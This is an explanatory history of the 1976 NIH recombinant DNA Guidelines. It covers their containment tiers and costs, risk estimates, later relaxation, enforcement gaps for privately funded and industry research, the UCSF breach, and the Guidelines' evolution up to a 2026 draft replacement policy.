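- **Purify the gene first.** If the wanted DNA made up at least 99 per cent of the sample by weight and was free of harmful genes, containment could fall by one step, either in the laboratory or in the host. P4 with EK2 became P3 with EK2, or P4 with EK1.

After cloning the gene, the researcher could apply to continue at P2 with EK1. The change required a rigorous description of the clone, good evidence that it was harmless, and the funding agency's approval. The strictest conditions therefore applied to the first stage, when researchers knew least about the DNA.

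Donald Brown, a reviewer of the draft, argued that purification was less helpful than it sounded because nobody could guarantee 99 per cent purity. Fredrickson replied that established methods, such as separating DNA fragments in a gel, could achieve it. The draft itself described the terms "characterized" and "free of harmful genes" as "unavoidably vague".

The Guidelines also covered animal cells as hosts. These cells can hardly survive outside a laboratory, so the concern was the virus that carried the DNA into them. Polyoma, a mouse virus that apparently does not infect people, could generally be used at P3 with DNA from harmless organisms. SV40 usually required P4 in experiments that produced virus particles.

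### How much stricter than Asilomar?

To show that the Guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar rules, NIH cited experiments that put the part of SV40's DNA that does not cause cancer into an *E. coli* plasmid. It wrote that the Asilomar rules allowed these experiments under minimal containment, whereas the Guidelines required P3 or P4.

The example probably exaggerates the change. The published Asilomar statement assigned purified, harmless segments of tumour-virus DNA to moderate containment, roughly P3, and allowed existing vectors. The Guidelines required P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3, to isolate the segment, and P3 with EK2 after tests had shown the clone to be harmless. The new rules were still clearly stricter, because the researcher could no longer use ordinary K-12 and needed a P4 laboratory to isolate the segment until an EK3 host existed.

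### What containment cost

NIH expected P1 and P2 to add little expense, because most laboratories already had the equipment. P3 required about one safety cabinet, costing roughly $5,000, for every three people. Replacing the ventilation in an older building would cost about $200 per square foot. At those prices, a 600-square-foot laboratory for six people would need $10,000 in cabinets and $120,000 in ventilation work. NIH acknowledged that some institutions might be unable to afford this.

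A small P4 suite with two 10-by-20-foot rooms would cost about $750,000 to build and equip. Fewer than 30 facilities in the United States could potentially meet the P4 standard, and not all of them would be available. NIH considered this shortage a safety benefit, since fewer high-risk experiments would mean fewer chances of an accident. But the shortage also meant that who did the research could depend on who had access to a facility. NIH was looking into ways to share its own P4 facilities with outside scientists.

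### One in a trillion

In its draft impact statement, NIH considered how likely a hypothetical low-risk experiment was to cause harm. Harm would require a chain of events, each possible only if the earlier ones had happened.

| Event | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|
| The organism contains foreign genes | 1 |
| It escapes from the experiment | 1 in 100 |
| It survives after escaping | 1 in 10,000 |
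| It becomes established and multiplies | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| It makes significant contact with other living things, carries a harmful gene, and makes enough of the protein to do damage | Unknown, so set at 1 |

Multiplying these gives 10⁻² × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹², or one in a trillion. NIH noted that this figure had to be compared with the number of organisms in the experiment and adjusted for how long the work lasted, but did not do that calculation.

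A dense *E. coli* culture contains about a billion cells per millilitre, or a trillion per litre. If the probability applies to each cell separately, the expected number of harmful events is about one in a litre of culture and about 0.01 in 10 millilitres.

This is a poor forecast, because setting the unknown steps at 1 assumes that every organism that becomes established goes on to do harm. If those steps together had a one-in-a-million chance, the expected number for a litre would fall to one in a million. Cells also don't escape independently, since one spilled flask can release billions of them at once. The "one in a trillion" figure is therefore weak evidence of safety, because the actual risk depended on steps that nobody had measured.

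By the same arithmetic, an EK2 host that barely passed the test could leave about ten surviving cells in every millilitre of dense culture, so laboratories still needed to handle it carefully.

### The evidence that lowered the levels

Infectious-disease specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 to consider whether foreign DNA could turn K-12 into an epidemic germ, and concluded that it realistically could not. K-12 did not establish itself in the human gut, and attempts to make it fully pathogenic by adding known disease genes had failed. This was strong evidence about K-12 itself, but less conclusive about foreign DNA that might pass from K-12 into hardier bacteria. By autumn, signers of the Berg letter were also lowering their estimates of the risk.

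NIH scientists tested the fear about hidden viruses more directly with polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice and causes them to make antibodies that reveal the infection. In a P4 laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, they put the complete polyoma genome into weakened K-12 and gave the living bacteria to mice by mouth or injection. Mice that received bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not become infected. The plaintiffs in *Mack v. Califano* had tried to stop this experiment.

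Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979) also tested the viral DNA without any bacteria, in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*. Injected DNA infected mice at average doses between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of a microgram, although it was some 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than whole virus. Animals that ate microgram quantities of it did not become infected.

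The injection result makes the bacterial result more convincing because it shows that the mice would have developed a detectable infection if enough working viral DNA had reached their cells. The feeding result matters because swallowing bacteria was one of the most likely laboratory accidents. But the experiments covered only one virus and did not test whether a fragment of viral DNA might cause a tumour years later.

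NIH published its first full revision of the Guidelines on 22 December 1978. The revision lowered containment for many experiments and exempted some entirely. It took effect in January 1979, although Johnson gives the publication date as the effective date. The paper on bare polyoma DNA appeared in March 1979, so it supported a relaxation that was already under way. The Falmouth meeting and the older studies of K-12 mattered more to the original decision to relax the rules.

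In January 1980, NIH made further reductions, lowering the physical containment required for some experiments with K-12, the host in about 80 per cent of all recombinant DNA studies. It lowered more containment levels that November. In July 1981, it exempted research with K-12 and a few other hosts from the Guidelines.

In April 1981, David Baltimore, who had signed the Berg letter, and Allan Campbell proposed making the Guidelines a voluntary code. In February 1982 the RAC voted 17 to 3 for an alternative by Susan Gottesman, who had chaired its working group on the revision. Her version kept the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and required review before certain experiments. NIH adopted it that April.

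## Whom did the Guidelines bind, and what happened beyond their reach?

In June 1976 the Guidelines governed only research in NIH's own laboratories and research it funded through grants and contracts. NIH (1976) sent copies to about 25,000 grantees and contractors and said it expected other laboratories to adopt the rules too, but nothing obliged them to. A biologist with a foundation's money could do an experiment at an open bench without breaking the Guidelines, even if the same experiment would have required a P4 laboratory under an NIH grant. The 1982 rules applied more widely, to institutions with NIH funding.

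| Who did the research | June 1976 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| NIH laboratories, grantees and contractors | Bound | Bound |
| Researchers funded by other federal agencies | Not bound | Bound once their agency adopted the Guidelines |
| Privately funded researchers at institutions with NIH money for recombinant DNA work | Not bound | Bound under the December 1978 revision |
| Companies with no such federal money | Not bound | Voluntary, except where local law applied |

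Critics noticed the gap immediately. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the historian Susan Wright divided the dissenters of 1976 into three main groups, one of which was worried about research done without government funding.

### A condition of funding

NIH issued the Guidelines under the Public Health Service Act, which gave it general powers to conduct and support research. It could attach conditions to its funding, but it had no licensing system for laboratories and no power to fine them. The penalty for breaking the rules was the loss of the grant or contract. Because NIH nearly always awards grants to institutions, a university was responsible for what its researchers did.

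Losing NIH funding was a threat to a university department, since NIH paid for a large share of American biomedical research, but not to a company that had never applied for a grant.

Scientists generally urged Fredrickson not to turn the Guidelines into federal regulations, while some members of the public wanted him to. The scientists mainly argued that estimates of the risk were likely to change, and that NIH could rewrite guidelines faster than a department could amend regulations or Congress could amend a law. Supporters of regulation proposed a compromise in which the Guidelines would apply to NIH-funded work until regulations were ready.

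Fredrickson sided with the scientists for the time being. He left the question of regulations open and promised the public at least as much chance to comment as under formal rulemaking. In its draft impact statement, NIH acknowledged that a statute would cover everyone in the same way and include enforcement and penalties. It listed as drawbacks the cost of new administrative machinery, the time Congress would need and the "relative inflexibility of law". It also considered asking the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety agency, to enforce the rules in the workplaces it already covered, which would require no new law.

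Later events mostly support the argument for flexibility. *Pathogen Security* makes the same case, and adds that scientists avoided restrictive legislation by acting early. NIH republished the rules five times between December 1978 and April 1982, usually to loosen them, a pace Congress would have struggled to match. But the first revision took two and a half years. Johnson notes that the 1976 text needed a built-in procedure for changing it, which the 1978 version supplied. NIH had to publish any proposed change in the *Federal Register* at least 30 days before a RAC meeting. The committee then discussed it in public, and the director decided.

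### How one application went through

Suppose that a university biologist in late 1976 wanted NIH money to clone random fragments of chicken DNA, which required P3 and EK2. William Gartland, the RAC's executive secretary, had proposed a procedure in a memorandum five days before the Guidelines came out. It had five main steps:

1. **The investigator** assessed the hazards and wrote the necessary containment levels into the application.
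2. **The university's biohazards committee** certified that it had reviewed and approved the facilities, procedures, training and expertise of the staff. The application also had to include a signed agreement, called a Memorandum of Understanding and Agreement.
3. **An NIH study section**, the panel of scientists that judged the proposal's merit, made its own assessment of the containment. It could recommend rejection if the precautions were so poor "as to be irresponsible".
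4. **The advisory council** of the NIH institute that would pay for the work looked at the proposal again.
5. **The Office of Recombinant DNA Activities**, a new NIH office under Gartland, checked the whole file. The institute needed its clearance before making the award.

If the office and the institute disagreed, the case would go to an executive committee of NIH officials and then, if necessary, to the RAC. Stetten, who chaired the RAC, would also chair the executive committee and make the final decision, so an applicant's appeals would come before him at both stages.

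Obligations continued after the award. The university had to send a fresh certificate every year. The biologist needed permission before switching from chicken to human DNA, and had to report accidents in which somebody swallowed recombinant material, got it through the skin or probably inhaled it. The institutes would write to investigators with projects already under way to ask whether their work complied. Any part of a project that did not comply had to stop, though researchers could petition to keep clones they had made under the Asilomar rules.

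Most of this checking was done on paper. NIH staff had to inspect every P4 facility, but they visited other laboratories only when they thought it necessary. For the chicken experiment, only people employed or chosen by the university were certain to review the laboratory itself. The local committee had to include a range of relevant expertise and report its members' names to NIH, but the 1976 rules did not reserve a seat for anyone from the surrounding community. Under the current rules, as *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* describes them, committees have at least five members, two of whom come from outside the institution and represent local interests.

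### Other agencies and industry

Fredrickson began trying to extend the rules before he issued them. He met officials from other federal departments, several of whom thought their agencies might adopt the Guidelines. On 2 June 1976 NIH met representatives of industry to explain the rules and find out what research the companies were planning. The Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association, the drug companies' trade body, agreed to form a committee to consider whether the Guidelines would suit its members.

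NIH also tried to use professional pressure. It planned a voluntary register of researchers, modelled on one in Europe, and asked journal editors to have authors describe the containment they had used. The journal request could influence some scientists whom the funding condition missed, because those with private money would still want to publish. It was less useful with companies, which often had commercial reasons to keep their methods secret.

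Extending the Guidelines to other federal agencies was fairly easy. An interagency committee brought together every federal agency that carried out, funded or regulated recombinant DNA research. Johnson reports that its members agreed to adopt the Guidelines and require their own grantees to follow them. This took no new law, because each agency could make compliance a condition of its funding. But the committee could not impose that condition on companies that took no federal money, and in March 1977 it recommended legislation.

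### Cambridge writes its own law

Cambridge, Massachusetts, acted without waiting for Congress. Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory there, and some of its scientists objected to having one in a crowded city. Mayor Alfred Vellucci took up their cause. The city council held its first hearing on 23 June 1976, the day NIH released the Guidelines, and in July it asked for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 work, which it later extended.

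The city then appointed a review board of residents, none of whom worked in the field. They spent months questioning scientists on both sides, and in January 1977 recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH Guidelines with some extra safeguards. The council passed an ordinance along those lines in February. It made the Guidelines binding on everyone doing recombinant DNA research in the city, no matter who paid for the work. It also set up a city biohazards committee and banned P4 experiments.

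The ordinance did locally what NIH could not do nationally. A board of laypeople had studied the evidence and reached a conclusion close to that of the RAC, which weakens the argument that only specialists could be trusted with these decisions. Several other local governments and states passed their own rules, giving scientists a new reason to want a single national standard, because a university in one town might face restrictions that a competitor elsewhere did not.

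### Congress tries and fails

Members of Congress introduced several bills in 1977. The strictest would have stopped all recombinant DNA research pending a risk assessment, while others would have licensed researchers and laboratories. Four committees held long hearings. Two major bills, S. 1217 in the Senate and H.R. 11192 in the House, got through their committees, but neither reached a floor vote before that Congress ended in 1978.

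In January 1980 Senator Adlai Stevenson of Illinois proposed a much milder bill, S. 2234, which would have required people not bound by the Guidelines to tell the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare what genetic engineering work they were doing. Congress took no action on it, so the government lacked even a compulsory list of private projects.

*Innovation in biosafety oversight* attributes the failure of the federal bills partly to the success of the NIH system. That is plausible, but biologists also lobbied hard against the stricter bills, and by late 1977 many of them had lowered their estimates of the danger. A member of Congress could reasonably have concluded that the system was working or that there was less to regulate than people had feared, and the two explanations are hard to separate.

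### The 1978 extension and voluntary compliance

In December 1978, NIH made better use of its leverage by extending the Guidelines to all recombinant DNA research at any institution that received NIH support for such work. A biologist funded by a foundation now had to follow the same rules as a colleague with an NIH grant, because a breach by either could put the university's funding at risk. *Innovation in biosafety oversight* explains that an institution with any federal funding for this research must still follow the Guidelines in all of it, including projects with no federal money.

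Seven days after publishing the revised Guidelines, which required a broader committee, NIH added fourteen members to the RAC, six of whom were not biologists. By then the RAC's decisions mattered to many more people than NIH's grantees.

The Guidelines still did not bind companies. In 1980 NIH added a section on voluntary compliance, which let a company register its local biosafety committee and its projects with NIH and have them reviewed much as a university's were. NIH agreed to protect trade secrets. A company that joined could later leave, and if it broke the rules, NIH had no grant to withdraw.

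Johnson wrote in 1982 that most industries had decided to comply. Companies wanted to avoid legislation and local bans, and an accident in a laboratory that had ignored the accepted standard would have been very hard to defend in court. The Food and Drug Administration, which approves new medicines, also announced in December 1978 that it intended to propose its own recombinant DNA regulations. But nobody had the authority to check whether companies complied, and a company that ignored the Guidelines had little reason to disclose it. There is better evidence that companies widely agreed to the rules in public than there is of what happened in their laboratories.

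Katja Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examined whether scientists' early action on recombinant DNA was a useful precedent for dealing with risks from AI. The main difficulty with applying the funding condition to AI is that private companies pay for most of the largest systems. These companies are more like the drug companies of 1976, which NIH could only ask to follow the Guidelines, than like university biologists.

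### The uncertified vector

The best-known early breach happened at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), which was bound by the Guidelines. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher in William Rutter's department, cloned the rat insulin gene in a new plasmid. The RAC had approved the plasmid in January, but the NIH director had not yet certified it, which the Guidelines required before researchers could use it. Ullrich's group learned of the mistake on 1 March. Rutter discussed the mistake informally with Stetten and recommended destroying the clones, which Ullrich did on 19 March.

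The group then repeated the work with a different plasmid after NIH had certified it, and announced the result in May. The replacement was less safe than the plasmid they had given up, and technically inferior to it. The breach was therefore procedural, and there is little sign that it exposed anyone to extra danger.

The reporting of the incident was more worrying, because UCSF's biohazards committee did not hear about it for months and then sent NIH an inadequate report. Fredrickson's office learned of it when a journalist from *Science* telephoned. The news became public that autumn. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that other scientists were asking how the California group had worked so fast under the rules, when a Harvard group was taking much longer on similar experiments.

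Stevenson questioned those involved at Senate hearings in November. The laboratory had lost its first clones and several weeks of work, but it kept its NIH funding. That was probably proportionate to the offence. But the system depended on people reporting their own mistakes through a local committee, and here the committee was among the last to know. Stetten knew informally in March, but that did not help either, because it never led to an official report.

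### From recombinant DNA to gene therapy, and a replacement for the Guidelines

*Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* recounts that the RAC had less to do by 1982 because laboratory work with recombinant DNA had proved generally safe. Its new role was in human gene transfer, or putting genes into patients. In April 1983 the committee agreed to help NIH respond to *Splicing Life*, a report that had suggested this role, and a working group recommended that the RAC oversee the first trials.

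*How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight* dates the RAC's first review of a trial protocol to 1989. The Food and Drug Administration also regulated these trials, and from 1995 it and NIH decided together which ones the RAC should review. A patient's death in a trial in 1999 brought closer scrutiny. The Institute of Medicine later advised NIH to send the RAC only truly novel protocols, and NIH followed this advice in 2016 by narrowing the committee's role. In 2019 NIH ended the committee's reviews of individual trials and gave it a new name and a broader brief on emerging biotechnologies.

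The Guidelines outlasted the committee that wrote them, and they now cover synthetic as well as recombinant DNA and RNA. A revision that took effect on 30 September 2024 set requirements for research on gene drive organisms, which carry a genetic change designed to spread through a population, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety NIH Revisions* (2024). Since June 2025, NIH has published the membership of every active local committee registered with it, as FASEB's *Washington Update* reports.

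NIH now plans to replace the Guidelines. It began overhauling its biosafety rules in September 2025 (NIH, 2025) and released a draft policy for public comment on 19 August 2026. According to the CITI Program (2026), which trains researchers in research rules, the draft would cover hazardous biological research whether or not it involved recombinant DNA, and would sort experiments into review categories by risk. Comments closed on 19 October. NIH scheduled the final policy for the autumn, and the Guidelines stay in force until that policy replaces them (NIH, 2026).
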